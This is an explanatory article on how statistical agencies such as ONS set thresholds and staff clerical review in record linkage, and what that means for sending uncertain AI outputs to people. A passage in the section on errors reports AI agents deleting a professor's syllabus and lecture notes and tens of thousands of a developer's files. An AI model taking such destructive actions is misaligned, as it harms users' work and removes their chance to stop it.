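# Routing uncertain AI outputs to human review: what record linkage practice shows

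## What do matching records and checking AI output have in common?

Record linkage means deciding which records, in one file or several, belong to the same person, household or business. National statistical agencies do this often, mostly to count people and combine data from different sources. For decades they have used computers to decide the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to trained clerks. Organisations that use AI to process documents or carry out tasks on a computer must now make a similar decision about which outputs a person should look at before anyone relies on them.

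In an invented example, a census form lists Margaret Holloway, female, born 14 March 1962, with a postcode in Leeds. A few weeks later, a survey interviewer in the same city records Margaret Holoway, female, with the same date of birth and a different postcode. Most people would guess that both records describe one woman, who moved house between the two dates, and that the interviewer dropped a letter from her surname. They couldn't be sure, because Leeds is a big city, and two women there could share a first name and date of birth and have almost the same surname.

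The Office for National Statistics (ONS) faced this problem with more than 400,000 survey records after the 2021 census of England and Wales. It had run a separate survey, the Census Coverage Survey, to estimate how many people the census had missed, and needed to know who appeared in both. *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (ONS, 2022) attributes the mismatches to missing information, spelling mistakes, scanning errors and changes of name or address. One automatic rule accepted two records as a match if forename, surname, date of birth, sex and postcode all agreed, and other rules tolerated some error. Automatic methods matched 93.1% of the person records, and clerks raised the total to 97.3%.

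The last few percent needed people partly because the fields that a computer compares may not contain the answer. Sadinle (2016) gives a toy example in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*: one file has a John Doe with only a birth year, 1990, and the other has John M., John H. and John G. Doe, all born that year. No formula can pick the right one from those fields. The ONS clerks, though, could also look at a record's alternative addresses, its occupation field, the other members of the household and an image of the paper form. If both Margarets live with a Desmond and a Kit, they are almost certainly the same person. Even then the clerk is using judgement. Shipsey and Edwards (2021) point out in ONS's plan for the exercise, *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, that if definitive rules existed for these pairs, the agency could have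 automated the decisions.

How much reviewing is left for people depends heavily on the data. Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-by-design*, linked 10,000 pairs of patient records from a health system. Their best algorithm found 388 matches by itself and left 303 pairs for reviewers, who confirmed 232 as matches, more than a third of all the matches found.

### Accept, reject or ask a person

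Linkage software gives each pair of records a match weight, a score that is higher when the two are more likely to match. The usual method goes back to a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. According to Kum and colleagues, the software commonly accepts every pair above an upper threshold and rejects every pair below a lower one. Pairs between the two thresholds, in the review zone, go to a person for clerical review.

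An AI system that reads invoices extracts the supplier, the date and the total, and gives each value a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely the value is to be right. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for one such product, explains that a confidence of 0.95 should mean a correct reading about 19 times out of 20, and suggests using the confidence to decide whether to accept a field automatically or flag it for human review. ServiceNow's *How Accounts Payable Operations integration with Document Intelligence works* describes a set-up in which the software creates no invoice if the confidence is below a threshold, and an accounts payable specialist has to open the case.

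An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a computer to get a task done. Suppose one is tidying a shared folder and proposes to delete 200 files. The software around it could score the proposal by how likely the user is to want it. The software would then run the deletion if the score is high, block it if the score is low, and otherwise show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the action.

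A score can sort cases into accept, reject and ask a person in all three settings, but the share of cases in each group differs greatly. Record linkage relies on its lower threshold because almost any two records taken at random belong to different people. When ONS tested its 2021 methods on data from the 2011 census, about 49.5 million pairs scored below the lower threshold and met none of the automatic rules, so nobody would look at them. An invoice reader doesn't have a large group of obvious rejects. The supplier still expects payment even when the scan is poor, so a low score mostly means more work for a person.

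The two fields have overlapped before. In 2000 the US Census Bureau used high-speed software to read handwriting on census forms for the first time, and it used the software's confidence to decide which fields to send to people. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004), the software accepted about 83% of the handwritten fields on forms that households had mailed back. The rest went to keyers, who typed what they saw in an image of each field. Based on sampling, the accepted fields were 99.6% accurate. Many of the "low confidence" readings were also correct, so keyers repeated some work the software had already done properly, as happens in any such system.

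### Two kinds of error

A linkage decision can go wrong by joining records that belong to different people (a false match) or by failing to join records that belong to the same person (a missed match). The counts below are invented and describe a small project that compares 50,000 record pairs.

| | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Linked** | 960 correct links | 10 false matches |
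| **Not linked** | 40 missed matches | 48,990 correct non-links |

Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, here 960 out of 970, or 99.0%. Recall is the share of all true matches that the project found, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96.0%. Plain accuracy is misleading here. It is 99.9% (49,950 correct decisions out of 50,000), but a program that linked nothing would still score 98% on the same data. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) makes this point about any measure that relies on the bottom right-hand cell, the count of correctly rejected pairs, which is nearly always very large.

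Among the uncertain pairs, moving a single threshold reduces either false matches or missed matches but increases the other. The right balance depends on the purpose. Doidge and colleagues give the example of tracing people who may have caught an infectious disease, where it is better to find every possible match and discard the wrong ones later. A project that will contact people about a sensitive health condition has to avoid false matches, even if it misses more true ones.

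ONS wanted precision of at least 99.90% and recall of at least 99.75%. With the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, it tested whether automatic methods could meet both targets on their own. On 2011 data, these methods reached a recall of about 90%, and loosening the threshold to find more matches pushed precision below its target. Clerical review resolved this because a clerk who can see the household has more evidence than the score is based on, and so can correct both false matches and missed matches in the same set of pairs.

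The two linkage errors have rough counterparts in AI output. A system that accepts a wrong invoice total, or lets a deletion go ahead against the user's wishes, makes an error like a false match. Leaving a total blank when it is plainly on the page is more like a missed match, as is blocking a harmless deletion.

### Where deferral comes from

An automated system defers when it hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The theory of deferral started with machines that read documents. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. One of its goals was to fix the share of characters that the machine rejects instead of reading, and then to make as few errors as possible on the rest. An office with a fixed number of reviewers faces a similar problem. Chow's second paper,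 *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for when to reject and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Researchers now call the option to leave a case undecided the reject option.

Simple arithmetic gives the cut-off for such a rule. Suppose a wrong invoice total costs £20 to correct and a clerk's check costs £1. If the system's confidence is *p*, accepting the total costs 20 × (1 − *p*) pounds on average. Asking the clerk is cheaper when that exceeds £1, which happens when *p* is below 0.95. If a mistake costs £200 instead, the cut-off rises to 0.995.

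This assumes that the clerk decides correctly and that the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answer is right. Of 1,000 totals with a confidence of 0.95, about 950 should be correct. Language models do not reliably meet that standard. A match weight can be useful without meeting it. Doidge and colleagues note that turning match weights into probabilities needs stronger assumptions than using them to rank pairs, and a ranking is enough to set a threshold if clerks have examined sample pairs at each level of the score.

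Later work extended the idea. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system not to answer. The case may be ambiguous, like the three John Does, or novel, like an invoice in a layout absent from the training data. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who formalised selective classification in 2010. Their framework weighs coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, against risk, the error rate on those cases. Research on "learning to defer" also considers who will receive the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) mentions work on choosing among several experts and on training a model to compensate for their weaknesses.

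A recent test with AI agents shows why the quality of their confidence scores matters as much as the quality of their answers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents read patient records and answer audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its verdict, and a policy then decided whether to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more of the clinicians' time.

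Sadinle's paper connects the two literatures. It lets linkage software leave a record undecided, identifies this with the rejection option in the classification literature, and suggests that clerks match the leftover records by hand. It also sets separate penalties for leaving a record undecided, missing its match, and linking it to the wrong partner when the right one is also in the file. The last penalty should be considerably larger, because the mistake also spoils the right partner's match.

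### Errors in an estimate and errors in a single case

Agencies pay for this review because a linkage error shifts a published number. The clearest case is the census, which ONS combined with its survey by dual system estimation. The method works like counting the fish in a pond by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the census counts 900 people in an area and the survey finds 500, of whom 450 match a census record. The census counted 90% of the people in the survey. If it counted 90% of everybody, the area has 1,000 residents.

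If the linkage misses five true matches, the census appears to have caught only 445 of the 500, or 89%, and the population estimate rises to 1,011. Five false matches lower it to 989. In both cases, five wrong decisions change the estimate by about 1%. This is why ONS set targets that it calls extremely high by the usual standards of linkage. It is also why Scotland's Census added rounds of clerical review in 2022, after checks on live data found matches that the first round had left unlinked. For England and Wales, *2021 Census to Census Coverage Survey Matching Results* (Tomlin and Edwards, 2022) reports an estimated census coverage of 97%, based on the matched and unmatched records.

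But if the linkage makes five errors of each kind, the match count is back at 450 and the estimate is right, although ten decisions were wrong. Doidge and colleagues accept that, for some purposes, an analyst may choose the threshold that minimises the difference between false and missed links instead of their sum. That approach would not work in an accounts department, because if the system pays one supplier £5,000 too much and another £5,000 too little, both payments are wrong even though the total is correct.

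Damage from agents is even more concentrated, so a low average error rate is little comfort to the person whose files are deleted. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the files were recovered only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that the agent couldn't reach. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that a developer allegedly lost that many files to a coding agent two months earlier. That is over 450 files a second, so a person could have prevented the loss only by refusing the action before it began.

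The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Errors in an estimate cancel only if they are evenly distributed, and Doidge and colleagues warn that linkage errors are often associated with age, ethnicity and income. ONS found that its clerical matches came disproportionately from areas where people are hard to count, so dropping the review would have skewed the results against those areas as well as lowering recall. Some linkage also affects individuals directly. When a hospital merges two patients' records by mistake, the harm falls on those two patients, and Kum and colleagues note that practitioners often regard manual review as essential where a false match could have serious consequences. Hospital linkage is therefore probably a better guide than the census to how much a single error matters in AI review.

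### Four practices to compare

The agencies' experience can be summarized as four practices, all of which are in the ONS plan. The first is setting the thresholds. Before live matching began, ONS planned to have clerks judge sample pairs from the whole range of scores, and to set the upper threshold at the score above which they were certain every pair matched. Statistics Canada's *Record Linkage Project Process Model* (2017) places this choice at the design stage, along with the balance between the two kinds of error.

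The second practice is sizing the queue to fit the staff, and thresholds determine that size. ONS had 50 clerical matchers and finished within four weeks of receiving the final data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) describes a related search for people who had filled in the census twice, in which an algorithm accepts or rejects the clear-cut cases so clerks don't have to see them.

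ONS also audited finished work, sampling accepted matches to look for false ones and unmatched survey records to look for missed matches. The last checks are on the reviewers themselves, and these are easy to leave out if one thinks of the person as the safeguard. Shipsey and Edwards expected the clerks to make most of the mistakes, even though the computer would make most of the matches.

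## How do statistical agencies decide which record pairs need a person?

The size and content of the clerks' queue depend on how an agency calculates the match weight and where it puts the two thresholds. *Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) presents a method for doing both, developed at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. ONS used this method in 2021, and Canada, the United States and Italy had earlier built national linkage systems on it, according to *Cleaning and Using Administrative Lists* (Winkler, 2018). Agencies still use the weights, but they are wary of the error rates the theory attaches to them and usually have clerks review samples before settling the thresholds.

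### From agreements to a match weight

The software compares two records field by field and codes each result, either simply as "agrees" or "disagrees" or in more detail, such as "the surname agrees and is Brown" or "the surname is missing from one record". Each possible result has two probabilities. The *m* probability is the chance of that result when the records belong to the same person. For agreement it is below 100%, because people misspell names, move house and marry. The *u* probability is the chance of the same result when the records belong to different people, mostly by coincidence.

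Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, gives figures for date of birth from Elections Canada, which keeps the national register of voters. The agency used a sample of 49,000 records to estimate how accurate its dates of birth were, and counted how many voters share a typical date. For 9 July 1963, two records of the same person agree on the date 98.77% of the time (*m*), and records of two different people agree 0.01% of the time (*u*). The likelihood ratio, *m* divided by *u*, shows that agreement is about 9,900 times as common among matches as among non-matches. If the dates disagree outright, the ratio is 0.07% to 99.70%, or about 1 to 1,400.

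Fellegi and Sunter multiply these ratios across the fields or, equivalently, add up their logarithms. The logarithm of a field's ratio is that field's weight, and the sum is the match weight of the pair:

match weight = log(*m*₁/*u*₁) + log(*m*₂/*u*₂) + … + log(*m*ₖ/*u*ₖ)

The logarithm can use any base. In base 2, each extra point doubles the ratio. The table applies this to the two Leeds records from the introduction, Margaret Holloway and Margaret Holoway. The date-of-birth figures are the Canadian ones, and the rest are invented.

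| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forename | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.57 |
| Surname | one letter missing | 0.06 | 0.002 | 30 | 4.91 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.9877 | 0.0001 | 9,877 | 13.27 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.10 | −3.32 |
| **Whole pair** | | | | **about 5.6 million** | **22.4** |

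Because matches are rare, even a ratio of 5.6 million can leave some doubt. Suppose the survey covers 8,000 people in the city, all of whom also appear in a census file of 800,000. There are 6.4 billion possible pairs and 8,000 matches, so the odds against any one pair being a match start at about 800,000 to 1. Multiplying the odds of a match by 5.6 million gives about 7 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 87%. If the postcodes had also agreed (with *m* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.001), the weight would have been 35.5 and the probability above 99.99%.

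The weights mostly follow common sense. Fellegi (1985) points out in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* that agreement on a rare name adds more weight than agreement on a common one, and that a missing name neither adds nor subtracts weight. In the table, agreement on sex adds only one point because half of all strangers agree on it, but disagreement would subtract 5.6 because clerks and respondents rarely get it wrong.

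### Two thresholds from two tolerated error rates

Fellegi and Sunter set the thresholds using two limits on the errors an agency will tolerate, one on the share of non-matching pairs that the software accepts and the other on the share of matching pairs that it rejects. They sort every possible comparison result by its likelihood ratio, highest first. They then add up the *u* probabilities from the top until the total reaches the limit on false matches, and put the upper threshold there. To find the lower threshold, they add up the *m* probabilities from the bottom until the total reaches the limit on missed matches. Clerks review the pairs that fall between the two thresholds.

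In this invented example, the agency tolerates acceptance of 0.003% of non-matching pairs and rejection of 1% of matching pairs.

| Comparison result | Share of matches (*m*) | Share of non-matches (*u*) | *m*/*u* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields agree | 80% | 0.0001% | 800,000 | accept |
| One small difference | 14% | 0.002% | 7,000 | accept |
| One clear disagreement | 4% | 0.04% | 100 | clerk |
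| Two disagreements | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 | clerk |
| Anything worse | 0.5% | 98.9579% | 0.005 | reject |

Accepting the pairs in the top two rows brings the total to 0.0021%, within the 0.003% limit. Also accepting pairs with one clear disagreement would raise it to 0.0421%, far over the limit. Rejecting the pairs in the last row loses 0.5% of matches, and also rejecting pairs with two disagreements would lose 2%.

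Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule using the same comparisons and keeping to the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided than this procedure. For the same number of false matches, accepting pairs with one small difference settles 70 times as many matches as accepting pairs with one clear disagreement (7,000 divided by 100). A rule that accepted the worse pairs first would therefore reach the limit on false matches sooner and leave more matches for the clerks. The same argument applies at the bottom of the ranking, where the agency tolerates some missed matches in order to clear away non-matches. To reach both error limits exactly, the software would have to decide a few borderline pairs at random, which the theorem allows.

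Fellegi and Sunter chose to minimise the number of pairs left undecided because clerical work was expensive, and they thought a linkage that left many undecided was "of doubtful utility". *Matching and Record Linkage* (Winkler, 1993) gives an example of how a better rule can reduce this work. In 1987, the US Census of Agriculture used a home-made rule to look for duplicates in its mailing list. The software marked 6.6% of the records as duplicates and sent another 28.9% to clerks, who spent 14,000 hours on them. In 1992, software built on the Fellegi-Sunter model marked 12.8% as duplicates and sent 19.7% to clerks, who needed 6,500 hours. Some of the improvement came from better handling of typing errors rather than from the model.

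The tolerated false-match rate is the share of all non-matching pairs that the software may accept, whereas precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true matches. With 10,000 matching pairs and a million non-matching ones, the rule in the table accepts 9,400 true matches and 21 false ones, a precision of 99.8%. With ten million non-matching pairs and the same thresholds, it accepts 210 false matches. Precision falls to 97.8%, and the clerks' queue grows from about 11,000 pairs to 105,000. To maintain a given precision, an agency therefore has to lower the tolerated rate as its files get bigger.

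The thresholds also don't cover pairs that the software never compares. Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, so agencies usually compare only records that share something, such as a postcode, a practice called blocking. Fellegi and Sunter count every skipped pair as a rejection, so any true matches among them count as missed. In ONS's 2011 data, about 98.5% of true matches agreed on postcode. Comparing only pairs with the same postcode would have missed the other 1.5%, six times as many as ONS's target allowed, so ONS relied on later stages of matching to find them.

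### Why agencies test the thresholds on samples

Adding up the weights assumes that the fields are independent among matching pairs and also among non-matching pairs. In matching pairs, a mistake in the name must not change the chance of a mistake in the address. In non-matching pairs, sharing a name must not make the two people more likely to share anything else.

Fellegi's tutorial uses forename and sex as an example of counting the same evidence twice. If two records both have the forename Margaret, both almost certainly describe women, so agreement on sex adds almost no new evidence. Without the 0.99 points given for sex in the first table, the probability that the two records describe the same person drops from 87% to 78%.

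Families cause more trouble for a program that assumes fields agree independently. Suppose 40 people share a postcode, and two of them are relatives of Margaret with her surname. About 5% of her neighbours then have her surname, compared with perhaps 0.2% of people across the city. The program would treat agreement on both surname and postcode as 25 times rarer among non-matches than it is, and so give Margaret and her sister 4.6 points too many. Winkler's 1993 chapter describes this pattern in census data, where husbands and wives, or brothers and sisters, agree on every household field. The departures from independence were moderate among matches and "quite dramatic" among non-matches. Independence can also fail for strangers. Resnick (2017) notes that two different people with the same first name are more likely to share a surname, because both names vary with ethnicity.

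Clerks can also review pairs whose records lack the information needed to tell people apart. Winkler reports that when the US Census Bureau matched its 1990 census, the pairs sent for review were almost entirely people in the same household whose records lacked both first name and age, the only two fields that could distinguish household members.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that the weights might lose their meaning as probabilities if agreements on different fields weren't independent. They still expected the linkage to work well if the files had enough identifying information. That is reasonable for ranking pairs, since a pair that agrees on more fields will usually still score higher, but not for estimating error rates. If the *u* probability of a common family pattern is 25 times too low, the agency can accept far more false matches than its calculation allows for, and it can't detect this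 from the scores.

Even a better statistical model may not give reliable error rates without training data, meaning pairs whose true status somebody has already established. Software can estimate *m* and *u* without any known matches by looking for two distinct groups among the pairs. But Winkler found that when the records contain names and addresses, the two groups tend to be pairs with the same address and pairs with different addresses, rather than matches and non-matches. A model that allowed for selected dependencies fitted well, but he had used the pairs' true status to select them, and an agency rarely has that information. In the abstract of *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, he describes a method that works when most matches stand well apart from other pairs, but says that estimating error rates in general is "likely impossible" without training data.

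Dasylva (2014), in *Design-based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files*, says that most practical systems ultimately depend on clerical review or training samples. At Statistics Canada, where he worked, staff used the agency's linkage software to estimate weights and thresholds by hand, in repeated rounds. He also reports the criticism that spot-checking, a common way to set thresholds, has no sound statistical basis. The suggested replacement is a probability sample, in which every pair has a known chance of selection.

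In a simple version, clerks judge 200 random pairs from each narrow band of scores. If 199 of the 200 pairs in one band are matches and only 170 in the band below, the agency has a fair idea of where automatic acceptance should stop. It doesn't need to assume that the fields are independent, because the clerks have measured the share of matches directly. The clerks may make mistakes, though, and 200 pairs are too few to distinguish a false-match rate of 0.1% from zero.

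One pair of thresholds may not suit every record in a file. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Census Longitudinal Dataset, Methodology and Quality Assessment, 2006-2011* reports that staff sampled pairs separately to find cut-offs for different sub-populations. Employed people's records include job details that can agree between the two files, but records of people outside the labour force lack them, so the same score can mean different things for the two groups. The US Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C4* mentions weights and cut-offs as things a project might specify, but prescribes no values.

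### Setting the thresholds by cost

The Fellegi-Sunter rule leaves open how many errors an agency should tolerate. In *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, Tepping (1968) chose the decision with the lowest expected monetary cost. Fellegi later described Tepping's test as functionally equivalent to his own, and Fellegi and Sunter (1969) also suggested that an agency might choose its error rates by minimising expected losses.

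Let *p* be the probability that a pair is a match, *c* the cost of a clerical review, *a* the cost of a false match and *b* the cost of a missed match. If clerks always decide correctly, the three options cost, on average:

- accept: *a*(1 − *p*)
- reject: *bp*
- ask a clerk: *c*

The upper threshold is *p* = 1 − *c*/*a*, where accepting a pair has the same expected cost as asking a person. This is the formula used for the invoice totals in the introduction. The lower threshold is *p* = *c*/*b*, where rejecting the pair has the same expected cost as asking.

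Suppose a review costs £1, a false match £50 and a missed match £20. The software should accept pairs with a match probability above 0.98, reject those below 0.05 and send the rest to clerks. Margaret's pair, at 0.87, goes to a clerk for £1. Accepting it without review would cost £6.27 on average, and rejecting it about £17.50. In the Leeds example, the thresholds correspond to match weights of about 25.2 and 15.4.

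The review zone narrows as clerks become more expensive, and vanishes when *c* reaches *ab*/(*a* + *b*), about £14.30 here. Beyond that point, a review costs more than the mistakes it would prevent, even for the most doubtful pair. The agency should then use a single cut-off at *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 0.71, and accept every pair above it. An agency with no clerks is in the same position, and Winkler notes that it can set the two thresholds equal.

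Clerks' mistakes also shrink the review zone, because review no longer removes all the risk. If clerks wrongly decide 2% of matches and 2% of non-matches, the thresholds in the example move from 0.05 and 0.98 to about 0.10 and 0.97. The lower threshold moves further because nearly every pair near it is a non-match, and a clerk can make a £50 mistake by linking a pair that would otherwise have been correctly rejected.

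Tepping tried the approach on magazine subscriptions. Publishers had to decide whether an incoming order came from an existing subscriber, and staff at one publisher put the cost of a false match at $6.01 and that of a missed match at $2.59. Besides making a final decision, publishers could treat the order as a match or a non-match and check later, or check before doing anything.

| Probability of a match | Cheapest action |
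|---|---|
| Above 0.92 | treat as a match |
| 0.64 to 0.92 | treat as a match for now, and check |
| 0.19 to 0.64 | treat as a non-match for now, and check |
| Below 0.19 | treat as a non-match |

Waiting for the check before acting cost 77 cents whether or not the order matched, and one of the provisional actions always cost less on average. This result depends on the action being easy to undo, which is probably true when the worst outcome is a duplicate copy of a magazine.

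Tepping also avoided the independence assumption. He divided about 192,000 pairs into 52 classes according to how their fields compared. At least two people judged each pair, and he used the share of matches in each class as the match probability for every pair in it. The publisher's cost figures were tentative, and Tepping admitted that the cost of an error may be largely a matter of judgement, though he thought even rough guesses were extremely useful.

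Elections Canada also regards a false match as worse than a missed one. Block says a false match can put the wrong details into a voter's record, which is difficult to correct and may leave an eligible voter off the list. Staff can often correct a missed match later, for example when a new address arrives. Block prefers to accept a pair when the probability of a non-match is below a stated tolerance, and to reject it when the probability of a match is below a second tolerance. Managers can debate a tolerance of 2%, but a threshold of 25.2 on a weight scale has no meaning outside the linkage. In the cost rule, the two tolerances are *c*/*a* and *c*/*b*. Block adds that an agency that can't defer any decisions has to give up one of the tolerances and leave that type of error uncontrolled.

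### How ONS planned the 2021 match

ONS started from accuracy targets instead of costs. The targets were 99.90% precision and 99.75% recall for both people and households. Shipsey and Edwards calculate that in the 2011 census, the targets for people would have meant fewer than 650 false matches and fewer than 1,629 missed matches. The trial on 2011 data compared about 50 million pairs, so 650 false matches would be about 0.0013% of the non-matching pairs. A theoretical error rate would have to be extremely accurate to be useful at that level.

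ONS planned to keep the false-match rate in automatic matching below 0.01%, a tenth of the overall limit, leaving most of the allowance for clerks' decisions. Those decisions also helped set the weights. The software took its first *m* probabilities from pairs that the automatic rules had matched, then updated them as clerks decided more cases. Clerks were to review the most uncertain pairs first, because ONS had found that those were the most useful for training the software.

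A list of rules, which ONS calls matchkeys, ran alongside a second automatic method, a Fellegi-Sunter score. The score was based on forename, surname, date of birth and sex, for pairs that shared a postcode. For the trial, Shipsey and Edwards set the lower score threshold at 15.5 and the upper one at 27, then grouped the pairs by both their score and the result of the rules.

| Score | Matched by a rule | Not matched by a rule |
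|---|---|---|
| **Above 27** | 306,085: accept | 185: clerks review all |
| **15.5 to 27** | 221,430: accept, then audit a sample | 66,637: clerical review |
| **Below 15.5** | 3,109: clerks review all | 49,490,693: reject |

The upper threshold was based on where the two methods began to disagree. Only 185 pairs above 27 lacked a rule match, compared with 3,173 in the half-point band just below. The lower threshold depended more on workload. Clerks would have to check every rule match that scored below it, and raising it by 1.5 points would have added more than 15,000 checks, which the plan says would take too much time.

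The middle row departs most from the Fellegi-Sunter rule, which would send all 288,067 pairs between the thresholds to a clerk. ONS planned to accept 77% of them because a rule had also matched them. Staff compared these pairs with the final matches from 2011, reviewed those missing from that list, and found eight false matches among more than 220,000. Seven of the eight had scores below 17. A rule match was evidently much stronger evidence than a middling score, partly because the rules could use more of the address and recognise nicknames. This doesn't contradict the Fellegi-Sunter theorem, which guarantees the smallest review queue only for a given set of comparisons, because the rules in effect added another comparison.

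Pairs that passed both tests got a lighter check. About 4,000 of these 306,085 pairs did not appear among the 2011 matches, and clerks who examined 500 of the 4,000 found no false matches. If those 500 were a random sample, the 4,000 could still have included about 24 false matches, which is less than 0.01% of the 306,085 pairs.

The trial also showed that scores can be coarse. No pairs scored between 21.5 and 23.5, probably because four fields can produce only a limited number of combinations of agreement and disagreement. ONS could have set a threshold anywhere in that gap and got the same result. The scores clustered at the two ends of the review zone, so moving a threshold slightly there could add thousands of pairs to the review queue or remove them.

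### What ONS did with the live data

The Office for National Statistics dropped the upper threshold for the 2021 records. It describes a single threshold, found by clerical review, that separated possible matches from non-matches. The software accepted a pair if it scored above the threshold and a rule had also matched the two records. Pairs above the threshold with no rule match went to a clerk, however high their score. Pairs below it with no rule match were discarded.

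ONS accepted no pair on its score alone because it had found a small number of false matches even among the highest-scoring candidates. The plan had been inconsistent on this point. In its main text, clerks review all pairs scoring above 27 that no rule had matched, but in an attached overview, the software automatically accepts pairs above the upper threshold.

Even the highest scores were not enough for the software to accept a pair without review. This is probably because the rules had already removed most of the ordinary matches, leaving an unusually high proportion of awkward cases among the top-scoring pairs that remained. Suppose ten of the pairs scoring above 27 in the 2011 trial had been false matches, and that no rule had matched any of them. They would make up only 0.003% of the 306,270 pairs above 27, but 5.4% of the 185 that no rule had matched, which are the only ones that might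 need a clerk. With the costs used earlier, the software should accept a pair only if the chance of a false match is below 2%, so all 185 would go to a clerk.

In the final run, ONS used 35 rules to match people and found that three of them produced too many false matches. Deleting those three would have risked losing the true matches they found, so ONS kept them and had clerks review every match from these rules.

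If a trusted rule had matched a census record to one survey record, but another survey record also scored above the threshold against that census record, both pairs went to a clerk. The plan mentions twins at the same address, and a father and son with the same name, as cases where this check helps. The score for one pair can't show whether there are other plausible matches, so the software has to look at all the candidates for a record before accepting a match without review.

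All this caution probably added little work. On the 2011 figures, ending automatic acceptance by score would have added 185 pairs to a review queue of 66,637, an increase of less than 0.3%. The rules were already accepting nearly all the easy matches, so ONS could have a person check the few that only the score had found.

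## How many cases can a review team get through?

In the ONS trial on 2011 data, 66,637 pairs scored between the two thresholds without matching on any rule, and clerks would have had to look at all of them. How long that takes depends on how many pairs fall in each band of scores, where the thresholds lie, how many reviews each pair gets and how fast people work. The scores and thresholds together determine the number of pairs in the queue, and the rest is arithmetic:

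hours of review = pairs in the queue × reviews per pair ÷ reviews per hour

### What moving a threshold does to the queue

The table groups the half-point score bands that Shipsey and Edwards give for the trial.

| Score | Not matched by a rule | Matched by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 27 | 28,062 | 204,532 |
| 21.5 to 25 | 475 | 10 |
| 17 to 21.5 | 13,748 | 1,064 |
| 15.5 to 17 | 24,352 | 15,824 |

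Raising the lower threshold from 15.5 to 17 would remove 24,352 pairs with no rule match from the queue, more than a third of the total. Raising it from 21.5 to 25 would remove only 475.

ONS still decided against a lower threshold of 17, because clerks would have had to check another 15,824 rule matches. That figure leaves out the 24,352 pairs that would have left the queue, so clerks would have had about 8,500 fewer pairs to check overall. But the saving might not have lasted, because survey records that are still unmatched go on to later stages, and the last of these is much slower than comparing two records.

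### How fast the matchers worked

In July 2020, ONS researchers watched five clerical matchers for a full day each during a census rehearsal. The results, which Shipsey and Edwards attached to their plan, give speeds in clusters per hour, excluding breaks. A cluster is a set of records, often just a pair, that needs a decision.

| Task | What the matcher does | Clusters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Individual matching | decides whether two or more records are the same person | 53.7 (fastest matcher) |
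| Household matching | compares two households and their members | 21.2 and 30.5 |
| Presearch | looks for one survey record among up to 15 census records | about 18 |

Presearch went at almost the same speed whoever did it, and the researchers thought the pace depended on the number of records on the page. Household matching speed varied more, partly because the slower matcher had misunderstood how the screens worked. The software also slowed matchers down because some names didn't load on the main screen and the program went back to the first page after each household match. Writing notes to experts took time too, and most matchers needed 10 to 20 minutes to get started each morning.

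Some of these delays are easy to fix. The researchers recommended better screens, more practical training and putting similar clusters one after another, because matchers sped up when consecutive cases looked alike. But aiming for speed alone is risky. The fastest matcher rarely asked an expert for help, and the researchers wanted to check that person's accuracy before drawing conclusions. The test covered only five people for one day each, so the figures are only a rough basis for planning.

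### A staffing estimate

For the live operation, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) employed 50 clerical matchers, including nine experts and four supervisors. The team made 22,527 matches, and the software made 425,859. The number of clerical matches understates the team's workload because it leaves out the pairs they reviewed and rejected. Each pair was also reviewed twice, and a third time if the first two decisions conflicted, because ONS found that this gave better results.

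This illustrative estimate combines the 2011 queue with the 2021 team. Suppose the first two reviews conflict for 10% of the 66,637 pairs, so the queue needs about 140,000 reviews. If matchers average 40 reviews an hour, the queue would take about 3,500 hours. A team of 37 people, each matching for six hours a day, would have 4,440 hours in four five-day weeks.

| | Reviews | Hours | Weeks for 37 matchers |
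|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews, some a third, at 40 an hour | 140,000 | 3,500 | 3.2 |
| The same at 20 an hour | 140,000 | 7,000 | 6.3 |
| One review each, at 40 an hour | 66,637 | 1,670 | 1.5 |

The team has to average about 32 reviews an hour to finish in four weeks. At 40 an hour, it finishes with most of a week to spare. If it manages only 20, it misses the target by more than two weeks, and ONS would need another 22 matchers to finish on time. How often reviewers disagree matters much less. If 20% of pairs needed a third review instead of 10%, that would add less than 170 hours of work.

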